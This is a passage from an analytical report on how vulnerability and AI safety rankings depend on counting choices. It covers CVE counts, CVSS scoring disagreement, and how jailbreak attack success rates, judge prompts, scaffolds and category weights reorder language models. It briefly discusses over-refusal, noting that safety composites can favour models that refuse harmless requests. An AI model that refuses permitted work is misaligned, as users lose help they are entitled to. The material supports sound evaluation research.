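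Roll-up also leaves the total number of vulnerabilities in a product unchanged, so the 2025 change could not by itself reverse a comparison of two products by total CVE count. It can affect a comparison that counts only flaws covered by the list. SecurityWeek's *MITRE Releases 2025 List of Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Vulnerabilities* (2025) reports advice to use the Top 25 as a benchmark when evaluating software suppliers. Suppose one supplier's product has ten flaws in privilege management (CWE-269) and two heap overflows, while another's has three and six. A buyer who counts only flaws covered by the Top 25 would find 12 in the first product and 9 in the second with the 2024 list, but 2 and 6 with the 2025 list, so the first product would look worse with the 2024 list and better with the 2025 list.

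Another edition with unconverted labels would allow the first comparison of two years without roll-up. MITRE's *News & Events* (2026) had announced no 2026 list by 28 October, when MITRE released version 5.0 of CWE. That version has 956 weaknesses, 16 of them new, and introduces an "Overlaps" relation for entries that cover some of the same flaws. Without roll-up, records that would have been assigned to an existing entry can go to a new one, so the next ranking may shift again even if developers make the same mistakes as before.

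## CVE counts and CVSS scores as measures of product security

The CWE Top 25 ranks kinds of weakness, but buyers and journalists more often want to rank products, and the easiest way is to count each product's CVE records. By that measure, the Linux kernel was the least secure product of 2025, followed by Windows 10, Android, Adobe Experience Manager and macOS, according to figures in The Stack. The same article warns that a high count can also mean many people examine a product's code, or that its maker runs a good programme for finding flaws. The count alone cannot distinguish these explanations from poor security, because nobody knows how much searching produced it.

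### Four kinds of bias

Steve Christey of MITRE's CVE team and Brian Martin of the Open Sourced Vulnerability Database (OSVDB) maintained two of the main public lists of vulnerabilities. Christey and Martin (2013), in *Buying Into the Bias*, complained that people typically misuse such lists to decide which of two competing products is more secure. They described four kinds of bias:

- selection bias, from which software researchers examine, which flaws they look for and which sources a database monitors;
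- publication bias, from how much of what they find researchers and databases publish;
- abstraction bias, from how many identifiers a database gives to a set of related flaws;
- measurement bias, from mistakes in verifying, rating and recording a flaw.

A single researcher can cause a visible selection bias. In August 2008, one person with a simple method for finding symlink flaws (mistakes in how programs handle files that point to other files) produced a spike that stood out in ten years of data. Selection bias also affects product comparisons. Christey (2006) recalled in *Open Letter on the Interpretation of “Vulnerability Statistics”* that people thought browser vulnerabilities only affected Internet Explorer until researchers started to examine other browsers.

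Publication bias can lower a vulnerability count as easily as raise it. Christey and Martin knew of a prominent researcher who had published many flaws in industrial control systems and then began keeping new ones private for a business. They expected articles to discuss the change in the number of such flaws without mentioning the reason. Vendors also differ in what they disclose, since one may fix everything an auditor finds without announcing it while another publishes advisories for trivial problems.

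Analysts often assume the worst possible impact when a vulnerability report is vague. A product can therefore get higher severity ratings because the people who report its flaws describe them poorly.

### One flaw or several

Christey and Martin considered abstraction the most common problem in analysing the data. One database may give ten vulnerabilities a single identifier, while another gives each its own.

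In a 2006 letter, Christey wrote that if the same SQL injection vulnerability affected several programs within one product, OSVDB would create a record for each program, while CVE would combine them into one. From a few hours' preliminary work, Christey estimated that OSVDB would have about 50% more records than CVE for the same underlying vulnerabilities.

The difference depends on how a product's flaws are distributed, so it can change a ranking, which a uniform 50% difference would not. In a hypothetical example, product X has one SQL injection flaw that affects six programs, and product Y has four unrelated flaws. CVE's rule gives X one record and Y four, while OSVDB's rule gives X six and Y four, which reverses their order.

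Shared code makes the same problem larger. Heartbleed was a flaw in OpenSSL, an encryption library that more than 100 vendors had built into their products. According to *BHUSA15* (2015), a set of notes on a security conference talk, the company Secunia counted it as 210 vulnerabilities, the speakers counted it as one, and some of the audience counted it as three. Having 210 entries helps customers work out which products to patch, but it overstates how many mistakes programmers made.

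### The Linux kernel before and after 2024

The Linux kernel's developers long avoided CVEs because they thought outsiders often assigned them for bad reasons. In February 2024 the project became its own CVE Numbering Authority (CNA), and its count rose sharply. *Patch me if you can* (2025) puts the earlier rate at about 84 CVEs a year between 2006 and 2018. Leemhuis (2024) noted that the new CNA team had published 1,003 within 78 days, about twelve years' worth at the old rate.

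The rule for assigning a CVE had changed, but the code had not suddenly become worse. Linux kernel documentation's *CVEs* explains that almost any kernel bug might be exploitable and that this is not always clear when the bug is fixed, so the team is "overly cautious" and assigns a number to any bugfix it identifies. Jones (2024), a member of the team, reports in *How kernel CVE numbers are assigned* 863 assignments from 16,514 code changes, or about 5%, so *Patch me if you can* goes too far in concluding that nearly every kernel defect is now a CVE. In that first round, three people reviewed every change. Three votes in favour were enough for a CVE, and two led to a second review.

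Jones says the team includes less serious bugs because people use the kernel in too many ways for the team to judge severity for everyone. A flaw that attackers cannot reach on one system may be easy to exploit on another. This policy is sensible for people who maintain kernels and want to miss nothing, but it makes comparisons with other products much harder, since a vendor that assigns CVEs only to proven vulnerabilities would have a lower count for equally safe code.

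The years in the kernel's CVE identifiers can also mislead, because each is the year developers fixed the bug, not the year the CVE was published. In December 2025, Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior kernel maintainer, published a table of the kernel CVE team's first 10,000 CVEs, of which it had rejected 254. The table has 4,375 identifiers with years from 2019 to 2023, before the kernel was a CNA. It has 2,460 for 2025, while the security company Mondoo counts 5,803 kernel CVEs published that year. A chart of kernel flaws by year would look very different depending on which date its author used.

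The amount of searching for vulnerabilities also changed in 2026. *The Linux Kernel Is Approaching 2,000 CVEs Per Release* (2026) reports that the number of CVEs fixed in a typical release rose from about 500 to nearly 2,000 as AI models analysed the code. In July the kernel team published 432 CVEs in two days, according to Slashdot's *Linux Kernel Team Publishes 432 CVEs In Two Days*. Some of these bugs may be new, but AI tools also find old ones, and fixing those makes the kernel safer while raising its CVE count.

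### What the 2025 total counts

Even the total for all software depends on who counts. Two security companies report different figures for 2025: Socket gives 48,185 CVEs, up 20.6% from 2024, and Zafran gives 46,407, up 16%. Analysts can differ, for example, over whether to include rejected identifiers or which date to use.

*What Do 2025 CVE Numbers Mean?*, an essay for a threat report by the security company Flashpoint, compares the year's total of 48,175 CVEs with the 44,146 vulnerabilities that Flashpoint's database, VulnDB, tracked for the same year. VulnDB includes every CVE as well as flaws that have none, so the essay concludes that at least 4,000 of the year's CVEs do not represent distinct vulnerabilities. It attributes part of the gap to researchers who "farm" CVEs, for instance by requesting a new identifier for each slightly altered copy of the same hobby software.

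However, according to the essay, a CVE published in 2025 may describe a flaw disclosed earlier. If 5,803 kernel CVEs were published in 2025 and only about 2,460 were for bugs fixed that year, more than 3,000 were for bugs fixed earlier. If VulnDB dates those flaws by when they were fixed, they could explain most of the gap without any farming.

The total also leaves out vulnerabilities that have no CVE, and VulnDB lists more than 116,000 of these across all years. Counts for past years also keep growing as people work through old records. *Vulnerability Counts Are a Moving Target* reports that VulnDB's count for 2012 was 8,822 in January 2013 and 10,856 almost eight years later. Compared with the original 2011 count of 7,911, the increase for 2012 went from 12% to 37%, but the second comparison is unfair because the 2011 count would have grown too. (The article gives 10% and 28%, apparently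 because it divides by the 2012 count.)

Developers do not always agree that a CVE reported in their software is a vulnerability. In *Confusing Value with Enumeration*, Schloegel, Klischies and colleagues (2025) checked 1,803 CVEs that researchers had claimed as their own discoveries in 304 papers at four leading security conferences. At least two experts reviewed each CVE to see how the developers had responded.

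| Outcome | CVEs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Developers fixed the problem | 1,135 | 63% |
| Developers confirmed it without a fix | 54 | 3% |
| Details still withheld | 274 | 15% |
| Software apparently no longer supported | 101 | 6% |
| Too little public information | 161 | 9% |
| Developers ignored the report | 26 | 1% |
| Developers opposed it | 52 | 3% |

Schloegel and colleagues report that 34% of the CVEs lacked public confirmation or were in dispute. The largest part of these were withheld records, and developers disputed only 3%, so the figure reflects missing evidence more than false reports. The 63% counted as fixed may be too high, because several CVEs sometimes described essentially one bug and the team counted each of them.

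Organisations that can issue CVEs for other people's software, such as MITRE, assigned 49 of the 52 opposed CVEs. Vendors that issue CVEs for their own products assigned only three, probably because they check a bug before giving it a number. But Schloegel and colleagues point out that these vendors can also benefit from not assigning a CVE, because their products then look safer. Such vendors therefore have some control over where they rank.

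### Which records get a severity score

Many analysts take severity scores and other details from NIST's vulnerability database, the NVD. Until April 2026, NIST staff aimed to "enrich" every CVE by adding these details. NIST (2026) then announced that staff could no longer keep up with submissions, which had risen 263% between 2020 and 2025. Staff enriched nearly 42,000 records in 2025, but a backlog remained.

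Since 15 April 2026, the NVD has given priority to three groups, which The Hacker News (2026) lists as:

- vulnerabilities in CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws;
- vulnerabilities in software that the federal government uses;
- vulnerabilities in critical software, such as programs that run with special privileges or control access to data.

The NVD still lists the others, but does not schedule them for enrichment unless someone asks and staff have time. It also moved its backlog of records from before March 2026 into the unscheduled group. Products that federal agencies use will now tend to have more complete records than similar products they don't use. The average severity of enriched records could also rise after April 2026 just because the NVD changed which records it enriches.

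NIST has also stopped routinely adding its own severity score when the CNA has already supplied one, so analysts who compare products will more often have to rely on the vendors' scores alone.

### How CVSS turns judgements into a number

Weighting flaws by severity seems better than just counting them, since one product may have many trivial flaws and another a few disastrous ones. In version 3.1 of CVSS, an assessor answers eight questions about a vulnerability. Four concern how hard it is to exploit: where the attacker must be (attack vector, $AV$), how complex the attack is ($AC$), what privileges it needs ($PR$) and whether a user must do something ($UI$). Three concern the loss of confidentiality ($C$), integrity ($I$) and availability ($A$). The last, scope, asks whether the attack can affect anything beyond the security boundary of the vulnerable component.

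The answers are ordinal, meaning that they have an order but no fixed distance between them. The impact on confidentiality, for example, is none, low or high. CVSS replaces these with 0, 0.22 and 0.56. If the scope is unchanged, it then calculates

$$\text{Impact}=6.42\,\bigl[1-(1-C)(1-I)(1-A)\bigr]$$

$$\text{Exploitability}=8.22\times AV\times AC\times PR\times UI$$

The base score is the sum of the impact and exploitability scores, rounded up to one decimal place and capped at 10, or zero if there is no impact. For example, a flaw might be exploitable over a network by anyone without an account, require a user to open a file, and cause a total loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability. Its impact is 5.87 and its exploitability is 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.62 = 2.84, so its base score is 8.8. A changed scope requires a longer formula, which includes a term raised to the 15th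 power.

The official CVSS specification gives no reason for these constants, but *Measuring the Common Vulnerability Scoring System Base Score Equation* (Mell, Spring and colleagues, 2022) describes how they were derived. The experts who maintain CVSS sorted a set of real vulnerabilities into five levels of severity, then hired mathematicians to find an equation that would put each vulnerability in the score range for its level. No equation fitted perfectly, so the specification allows for a deviation of up to 0.5 points.

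Mell and colleagues tested the result by asking 12 of those experts to compare pairs from 66 combinations of answers, which cover 90% of the vulnerabilities in the NVD. They combined the judgements by vote and looked for the set of scores closest to the official ones that agreed with the vote. The two sets differed by 0.13 points on average and 0.40 at most. The equation therefore reproduces its maintainers' opinions well, but the test cannot show whether those opinions match the harm that vulnerabilities do.

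### Why averaging the scores is disputed

The experts in that test said only whether one vulnerability was equal to, worse than or much worse than another. Their judgments support the order of the scores, but give little reason to think that the step from 4 to 5 is as large as the step from 8 to 9, and the steps must be equal for an average score to be meaningful.

Suppose product X has two flaws, with CVSS scores of 9.8 and 3.8, and product Y has two flaws that each score 7.0. Y looks worse because its mean score is 7.0 and X's is 6.8. CVSS rates 3.8 as low, 7.0 as high and 9.8 as critical, with medium between low and high. If a low flaw counted as 1 and each level were ten times as bad as the one below, X's flaws would total 1,001 and Y's 200, so X would look about five times as bad. The product comparison reverses even though both scales put the flaws in the same order.

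A product's average severity can also fall as researchers find more flaws in it, whatever the scale. A product with one known flaw at 9.8 has an average of 9.8, but if researchers find ten more at 4.0, the average falls to 4.5. Socket reports that the average severity of all CVEs stayed stable at 6.60 in 2025. That figure depends heavily on how many minor flaws people reported and on which records had a score. By Mondoo's count, 85% of that year's kernel CVEs had no score, because the kernel team chooses not to score them.

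Jonathan Spring, one of the two lead writers of the NIST test, was also among the main critics of CVSS. In a 2018 paper, he and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University objected that nobody had justified the formula "empirically or theoretically". *Time to Change the CVSS?* (Spring, Hatleback and colleagues, 2021) criticised the system for leaving out context and danger to human life, for instance from a flaw in a medical device. The 2022 test partly answers the 2018 objection by giving the formula some empirical support as a summary of expert opinion, but it doesn't address the omissions criticised in 2021.

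CERT/CC, a vulnerability coordination centre at the same university, prefers a method that takes qualitative inputs and produces a decision about what to do, with no numerical scores. This leaves nothing to average, but it also makes the method less useful to someone who wants one figure per product.

### How far assessors disagree

All these calculations assume that two people would give the same answers about the same flaw. *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 196 people who use CVSS at work, each of whom assessed four of eight vulnerabilities.

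For a flaw in Google Chrome that attackers could exploit through a malicious file, about 70% of participants chose "network" as the attack vector and 30% chose "local". Participants split roughly 60 to 40 on scope for every vulnerability where the researchers tested it. The next table shows how those two answers affect the score of the flaw calculated above, with everything else unchanged.

| Attack vector | Scope unchanged | Scope changed |
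|---|---|---|
| Network | 8.8 (high) | 9.6 (critical) |
| Local | 7.8 (high) | 8.6 (high) |

Reasonable people can therefore differ by almost two points. Mondoo cites a real case in which CISA scored a vulnerability 9.8 and IBM scored it 4.4.

Years of experience with CVSS made no measurable difference to accuracy. Consulting the official documentation improved accuracy, but about 30% of participants had never read it.

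Nine months later, 59 participants each reassessed two of the vulnerabilities, and 68% of the participants changed at least one severity level. Of the 118 reassessments, 51 (43%) gave a different level, 27 of them higher and 24 lower. This kind of inconsistency would therefore partly cancel out in an average over many flaws. Averaging would not cancel out a lasting difference between organisations, such as one always reading scope more broadly than another.

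Wunder and colleagues chose vulnerabilities and questions that experts had already found difficult, so disagreement on an ordinary flaw is probably lower. Half of the repeated assessments also concerned missing safeguards that an attacker cannot exploit directly, and several participants thought CVSS was unsuitable for those. In normal work, coworkers often review a score before anyone uses it.

### Scores from different versions

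CVSS has had several versions since 2005, and their scores are not on the same scale, except for versions 3.0 and 3.1, which use the same base equation. Version 2 changed the formula partly because the old scores bunched together around a few values, according to a history by CVSS-SIG, the group that maintains the standard. Version 3 added a scope metric and changed the calculation again. In the NVD, Heartbleed has a score of 5.0 under version 2 and 7.5 under version 3.1. An analyst who compared an old product's version 2 scores with a new product's version 3 scores could see a difference that came only from the formula.

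The problem continues with CVSS 4.0. Mondoo found that only 24% of 2025 CVEs had a 4.0 score, and that one organisation, VulDB, had supplied about half of those scores. The version used to score a product's flaws therefore depends partly on who publishes its CVE records.

### Where counts and scores are useful

The numbers still have some value. About 80% of participants in the study by Wunder and colleagues found CVSS useful, even though 85% thought it inconsistent. Jerry Gamblin of Cisco, quoted in CyberScoop, argues that most complaints come from people who treat CVSS as a complete solution, when it is one of several tools for measuring risk. A rough score may be enough for triage. A team with 500 unpatched flaws has to choose which to fix first, and an error of one point matters little if the team also considers whether attackers are using the flaw and whether the affected system is exposed.

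*How CVSS is DOSsing Your Patching Policy (and wasting your money)* (2013) compared CVSS scores with data on real attacks and found that choosing patches by score alone could lead to over-investment of as much as 300%. CVSS also cannot help with CVE records that have no score. After the July 2026 batch of Linux kernel CVEs, Jan Schaumann wrote that it was no longer feasible to prioritise kernel changes one by one (quoted in Alsawaf, *Re: 432 Linux kernel CVEs*, 2026). The kernel project advises users to install every released update.

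Counts can show trends if the counting rule stays fixed. Christey's letter warned that even counts from a single database can't be compared over time unless its editorial policy has stayed the same. Analysts should also count each year's flaws after the same delay, for example by comparing the January 2013 count for 2012 with the January 2012 count for 2011. Such a trend shows how many flaws people reported, which helps in planning a security team's workload. To treat it as a trend in the software's safety, an analyst would also have to know that people had searched for flaws about as much each year.

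### What counts as one finding in a model scan

A report on a language model may also count "findings" or "vulnerabilities", which raises the same abstraction problem. In the constructed six-probe example, a finding could be a failed response, a probe the model fails at least 20% of the time, or a category with a mean failure rate of at least 20%. The last row uses the four categories from earlier: jailbreaks, injection, leakage and harmful content.

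| Constructed data: number of findings | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed responses | 180 | 230 | 200 |
| Probes with a failure rate of 20% or more | 4 | 3 | 6 |
| Categories with a mean failure rate of 20% or more | 3 | 1 | 4 |

Model A has the fewest findings if each failed response counts separately, and Model B has the fewest under the other two rules. Jailbreak prompts that share a template can be counted together or separately, like the SQL injection flaw in several programs. If 50 variations all succeed, a report could reasonably list one weakness or 50.

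A failure rate adjusts for differences in effort, but it can't be calculated if a team searches freely for attacks and reports only the ones that worked. Suppose attacks succeed 0.5% of the time against one model and 1% of the time against another. A team that makes 1,000 independent attempts on the first model and 100 on the second should expect about five successes against the first and one against the second. The team has a 37% chance of finding no successful attacks on the second model, even though that model is twice as easy to attack.

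## How much the taxonomy matters beside other sources of error

The number of attempts, the judge that scores the responses, and the software around the model can each change a model's ranking even when the taxonomy stays the same. If their effects are much larger than the effect of the categories, an evaluator might reasonably ignore the categories.

### When two attack success rates can be compared

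*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives two conditions that together make a comparison of attack success rates meaningful. The rates must estimate quantities that are worth comparing ("conceptual coherence"), and they must do so accurately ("measurement validity").

Comparing success rates based on unequal numbers of attempts violates conceptual coherence. One paper reported a success rate of 89% for its own jailbreak method and 31% for a rival. The new method was in effect counted as successful if any of 392 responses to a prompt was harmful, while the rival had only one response. Even if each response has only a 1% chance of being harmful, at least one of 392 will be harmful 98% of the time.

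Chouldechova and colleagues also sent 160 prompts to Llama 2 7B Chat without any jailbreak, 50 times each, at a setting that makes responses more varied. At least one response counted as a success for 83% of the prompts. The best jailbreak in an earlier study of the same model reached 88%, though with a different judge.

The number of attempts per prompt can also reverse the ranking of two models. In a constructed example, one model has a 2% chance of failing on each attempt, whatever the prompt, and another always fails on 20% of prompts and never on the rest. Their attack success rates are 2% and 20% with one attempt per prompt, but 64% and 20% with 50 attempts, if one success is enough to count the prompt as a failure.

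Measurement validity fails if the judge makes different mistakes on different models. Let $\alpha$ be the true attack success rate, $t$ the share of harmful responses that the judge flags, and $u$ the share of harmless responses that it flags by mistake. The expected measured rate is

$$E=t\alpha+u(1-\alpha)$$

Suppose two models both have a true rate of 50%, and the judge is right about 80% of each model's responses. If $t$ and $u$ are 0.76 and 0.16 for one model and 0.90 and 0.30 for the other, the measured rates are 46% and 60%. Judges' errors can differ between models in practice. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study whose judges often mistook a distinctive safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but rarely made this mistake with other models.

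The prompts can also make a category's score wrong, and changing the category's weight can't correct that. One jailbreak study reported success rates above 80% for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on political activities that OpenAI prohibits. Chouldechova and colleagues read the ten prompts in that category and found that answering would clearly break the policy for one prompt, arguably for seven, and not for the other two.

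Category weights fall under conceptual coherence. An attack success rate is an average over a distribution of harmful requests, and the weights are part of that distribution. Comparing two models scored with the same weights is coherent in this sense, but the distribution may still be wrong for a particular reader.

### The wording of the judge's instructions

Zhang kept the models' responses fixed and changed only the judge's instructions. Six models each answered HarmBench's 400 text prompts once. Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the six, then judged every response under 12 versions of the instructions, all with the same definition of harm. DeepSeek V3's failure rate ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. Most of this range came from surface wording, since versions with the same structure and framing still differed by up to 20.1 percentage points.

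The ranking changed much less. Zhang compared rankings using Kendall's $\tau$, the share of model pairs in the same order in both rankings minus the share in opposite orders. The mean was 0.89, with a 95% interval from 0.80 to 0.96, so the rankings from two versions of the instructions differed on fewer than one of the 15 pairs on average. A stricter version raised the failure rates of most models together, so their order stayed mostly the same.

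In the published rates, only two pairs of models change order between versions. Sonnet swaps with GLM-5 and with Kimi K2.5, and all three are in the middle of the ranking. DeepSeek V3 is the least safe under every version, and MiniMax M2 is always the safest or tied for safest. The top of the ranking is less stable than Zhang suggests in describing both ends as stable. When Zhang resampled the prompts, MiniMax and GPT-4.1 changed order between at least two versions in 51.5% of resamples.

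The failure rate varied most for copyright, by 39.6 points across the 12 versions. Misinformation was next at 5.4 points, and the rate for harassment did not vary. Zhang suggests that people can reasonably disagree about whether a paraphrase of a protected text is harmful.

A category's weight determines how much this inconsistency affects the overall score. If a new judge changes the failure rate in category $c$ by $\delta_c$, the overall score changes by $\sum_c w_c\delta_c$. Averaged over the six models, the overall failure rate varies by 11.9 points across the versions. Copyright has a quarter of the prompts and can contribute up to 9.9 of those points, while the other six categories together can contribute at most 2.7. Copyright therefore accounts for about four fifths of the variation. Weighting the categories equally would cut its maximum contribution to 5.7 points, and removing it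 would limit the variation in the overall score to about 3.5 points.

The judge also affects how much the weights matter. Let $d_c$ be the gap between two models in one category and $d_{\text{rest}}$ their average gap in the others. Raising the category's weight by $\Delta$, and shrinking the other weights in proportion, changes the overall gap by

$$\Delta\,(d_c-d_{\text{rest}})$$

Suppose two models score the same outside copyright. Reducing copyright's weight from 1/4 to 1/7 shrinks the overall gap between them by 3.2 points if the copyright gap is 30 points under one judge, but by only 0.5 points if it is 5 points under another. An evaluator who hasn't chosen a judge therefore can't tell whether the choice of weights is important.

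This problem mainly affects studies that use a language model to judge copyright. HarmBench's own text-matching check doesn't depend on instructions. Without human labels, Zhang also can't determine which of the 12 versions was most accurate.

### Scaffolds, benchmarks and a very wide interval

Companies often run a model inside a scaffold, software that lets it use tools or splits its work into several steps. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six models on four benchmarks covering social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's opinions) and when to refuse. Each model answered directly and through three scaffolds, giving 60,112 scored responses in total.

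The benchmark explained 15.1% of the variation in outcomes and the scaffold explained 0.5%, a ratio of about 33 to 1. This ratio is a poor guide to effects on rankings, because a benchmark that is harder for every model lowers all their scores without changing their order. The order changes when there is an interaction, meaning that some models do relatively better on one benchmark or scaffold than on another. The interaction between model and benchmark explained 1.9% of the variation, and the interaction between model and scaffold explained 0.5%, so the ratio that matters for rankings is only about 4 to 1.

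An average effect close to zero can hide large changes for individual models. "Map-reduce", a scaffold that divides a question into parts and combines the answers, barely changed the average sycophancy score, but it made Claude Opus 4.6 worse by 16.8 points and Llama 4 better by 18.8. Across all four benchmarks, Llama 4 rose from fifth to second among the five models with complete results, Opus stayed first, and four of the ten pairs changed order. Three of the models were within 1.5 points of each other with map-reduce, so noise may explain some of the reordering. Map-reduce also removed the answer options from most of the partial questions, so it changed the test as well as the model's working conditions.

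Gringras then asked how far a single composite score reflects lasting differences between models. The generalizability coefficient $G$ measures this on a scale from 0 to 1. With $n_s$ scaffolds and $n_b$ benchmarks, its standard form is

$$G=\frac{\sigma_m^2}{\sigma_m^2+\dfrac{\sigma_{ms}^2}{n_s}+\dfrac{\sigma_{mb}^2}{n_b}+\dfrac{\sigma_{msb}^2}{n_s n_b}}$$

Here $\sigma_m^2$ is the variance of the models' true average scores. The other terms measure how much the differences between models depend on the scaffold, the benchmark, and the combination of the two (together with random error). Gringras estimated $G$ at 0.251. The interaction between model and benchmark made up about 59% of the random variance. Even with 12 benchmarks and eight scaffolds, the projected $G$ was only 0.51.

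However, the 95% interval for $G$ runs from 0.000 to 0.879, or from useless to very good. Gringras calculated it by drawing models at random, with replacement, from the five with complete results. A draw of five contains only about 3.4 different models on average, so a wide interval was almost inevitable. The data are consistent with a reliable composite as well as an unreliable one, so the study doesn't prove that composite safety scores are unreliable. It supports Gringras's narrower conclusion that nobody should base a release decision on this composite alone.

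The estimate also depends on the choice of benchmarks. Without the sycophancy benchmark, $G$ rises to 0.58, though its interval still includes zero. Even the headline effect of map-reduce, a drop in measured safety, shrinks from 7.3 points to 5.2 when the four benchmarks are weighted equally instead of the individual test cases.

### The case that the taxonomy is secondary

A sceptic can argue that the taxonomy matters little. In the judge study, the least safe model stayed last whatever the instructions, and Khan and Hadfield-Menell found that changing the scorer mostly reordered the middle ranks. A model that is safer than another in every category stays ahead under any weights. If models that refuse one kind of harmful request also tend to refuse the others, every sensible average should rank them in much the same order.

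Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) provide good evidence for that tendency in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*. They tested 61 model configurations on harmful requests in 18 categories and ten languages. The strongest common pattern in the results accounted for 7.4 times as much variation as the next. On a second test set the ratio was 3.3, just above their threshold of 3 for treating safety as a single trait. Many of the 61 configurations are the same model at different sampling settings, so they are not fully independent.

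The general argument long predates language models. *In Top-Down Decisions, Weighting Variables does Not Matter* (1998) applies a theorem by Wilks to choices such as hiring. Under common conditions, two differently weighted averages of the same variables have a very high expected correlation, so changing the weights leaves the ranking "almost constant".

Some algebra shows how far this goes. Suppose scores vary equally across models in every category and any two categories have a correlation of $r$. Two overall scores with weights $w_i$ and $v_i$, each adding up to 1, then have a correlation of

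$$\rho=\frac{r+(1-r)\sum_i w_iv_i}{\sqrt{\left[r+(1-r)\sum_i w_i^2\right]\left[r+(1-r)\sum_i v_i^2\right]}}$$

If the scores are also normally distributed, the share of model pairs that change order is $\arccos(\rho)/\pi$. The next table compares equal weights on six categories with two alternatives. One alternative, 40:20:10:10:10:10, uses the weights from the pooled average in the constructed example.

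| Correlation between categories | Pairs reversed by weights of 40:20:10:10:10:10 | Pairs reversed by weights of 80:4:4:4:4:4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19% | 33% |
| 0.5 | 8% | 18% |
| 0.75 | 5% | 12% |
| 0.9 | 3% | 7% |

Khan and Hadfield-Menell found that a category's average correlation with the others in its benchmark ranged from about 0.66 to 0.84, so the row for 0.75 is a fair guide to similar benchmarks. At that value, the two sets of scores would have a correlation of 0.99, much as the sceptic expects, but 5% of pairs would still change order.

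The models in those pairs mostly have similar scores. With the same correlation and the milder change of weights, two models would swap places about 1% of the time if they were half a standard deviation apart, and about 32% of the time if they were a tenth apart. The sceptic is right about models that are clearly ahead or behind, but a buyer choosing between two similar models can't rely on the same argument.

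Weighting categories by real use can produce weights as uneven as 80:4:4:4:4:4. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviews 210 benchmarks and proposes multiplying each category's failure rate by how often such requests occur. In its example with four categories, the rarest accounts for 0.05% of real queries and the most common for 5.9%. The most common would get 86% of the total weight.

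### Scores that point in opposite directions

The sceptic's argument also needs the correlations to be positive, and some safety measures conflict. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, collected results for 192 models on eight benchmarks. Item response theory comes from educational testing. It estimates a test-taker's ability $\theta$ from answers to questions that differ in difficulty $b$ and in how sharply they separate strong from weak test-takers, $a$. The chance that model $m$ passes item $j$ is

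$$P_{mj}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-a_j(\theta_m-b_j)}}$$

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues estimated a separate ability for each benchmark and looked for common factors in the estimates for the 134 models with complete data. A single factor explained 47% of the variance and three explained 77%. They named the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, but acknowledge that the data don't clearly show whether there are two factors or three.

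Scores on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which both reward refusing harmful requests, had a correlation of 0.89. Both had correlations between −0.67 and −0.77 with scores on OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful. Models that refuse more often do well on the first two benchmarks and badly on the third.

Suppose someone puts the three benchmarks on the same scale and averages them equally. If both negative correlations are taken as −0.72, the composite would have a correlation of about 0.85 with HarmBench and −0.32 with OR-Bench-Hard. Models with better composite scores would therefore tend to refuse more harmless requests. Refusal counts twice in the average only because two benchmarks measure it, which is the problem of duplicate categories again.

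Weights matter far more in such a composite. With only two measures, changing their weights from 2:1 to 1:2 gives overall scores with a correlation of

$$\rho=\frac{4+5r}{5+4r}$$

For two measures as similar as HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, the correlation between the two overall scores is 0.99, and about 5% of model pairs change order. When the measures are correlated at $r=-0.72$, the correlation between the overall scores falls to 0.19 and 44% of pairs change order, close to the 50% expected from unrelated rankings.

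This also helps explain why Zhang, Patel and colleagues found mostly one trait and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found several. The first study used only harmful requests, while the second included truthfulness, which was almost uncorrelated with refusal strictness. A scanner with probes for false statements, data leakage and toxic text is probably closer to the second study, so its ranking should be more sensitive to weights than a ranking from a benchmark of harmful requests.

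### Comparing the sources of error

The share of model pairs that change order is a rough common scale for comparing the sources of error. The last two rows use the regroupings of DiagSafe's published results.

| What changes | Pairs of models that change order |
|---|---|
| Wording of one judge's instructions (Zhang) | About 6% on average |
| Wording and judge model together (Zhang) | About 13% on average |
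| Scaffold instead of direct use (Gringras) | 1 to 4 of 10, depending on the scaffold |
| Merging DiagSafe categories in three ways | 1 or 2 of 55 |
| Averaging DiagSafe's 34 subcategories instead of its 11 categories | 0 of 55 |

The taxonomy looks like the smallest source of error in the table, but the rows involve different models and tests. Four of the five models in the scaffold comparison started within 6.4 points of each other, while DiagSafe's models are much further apart, so many of its pairs were unlikely to switch order. The table therefore gives stronger evidence that judges and scaffolds can reorder models than it does that taxonomies rarely reorder them.

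A fair comparison would apply several taxonomies and several judges to one fixed set of responses. No published study appears to hold the responses fixed and vary only the taxonomy. Zhang and Khan and Hadfield-Menell both reused responses, but they varied the judge. *First, do NOHARM* varied its severity weights, but those apply to levels of harm rather than categories. Regrouping DiagSafe's table holds the responses fixed, but a table of category averages can't show what would happen if individual prompts moved between categories.

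## Reporting practices that make a ranking robust

In the constructed example, any of the three models can look safest, depending on how someone groups and combines the same responses. A report can show which choices the ranking depends on and let readers recalculate it with their own choices, though it can't settle which method is right for every reader. Each practice below addresses a distortion from an earlier section.

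| What to publish | What it prevents or exposes |
|---|---|
| Failures and tests in every leaf category | Category sizes that act as hidden weights, and rates based on very few tests |
| A total that counts every test once | Extra weight for tests with several labels |
| One main aggregation rule, fixed before anyone sees the results | A rule chosen because it favours some model |
| Intervals and declared ties | Ranks that come from noise |
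| Tool version, configuration and checksum | Comparisons between runs with different probes or detectors |
| A file that maps each test to its categories | Unannounced changes of label, level or crosswalk |
| Ranks under other levels, weights and rules | A ranking that holds under only one taxonomy |
| A table of which models dominate which | A lead that depends on the weights but looks general |

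The first item takes almost no effort to include, yet reports often leave it out. Li, Fung and colleagues found that 26 of the 45 agent-safety benchmarks and related resources they surveyed lacked at least one basic figure, such as the number of tasks or tools.

The mapping file needs one row per test, with the test's identifier, all its labels and its parent category at each level. The team can then rescore old responses if the taxonomy changes between scans. MITRE's account of the 2025 Top 25 is a good example in most respects because it gives the formula, the collection dates and every change to the labels. It lacks only a ranking of the same records under the old roll-up rule.

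### A short report on the constructed scan

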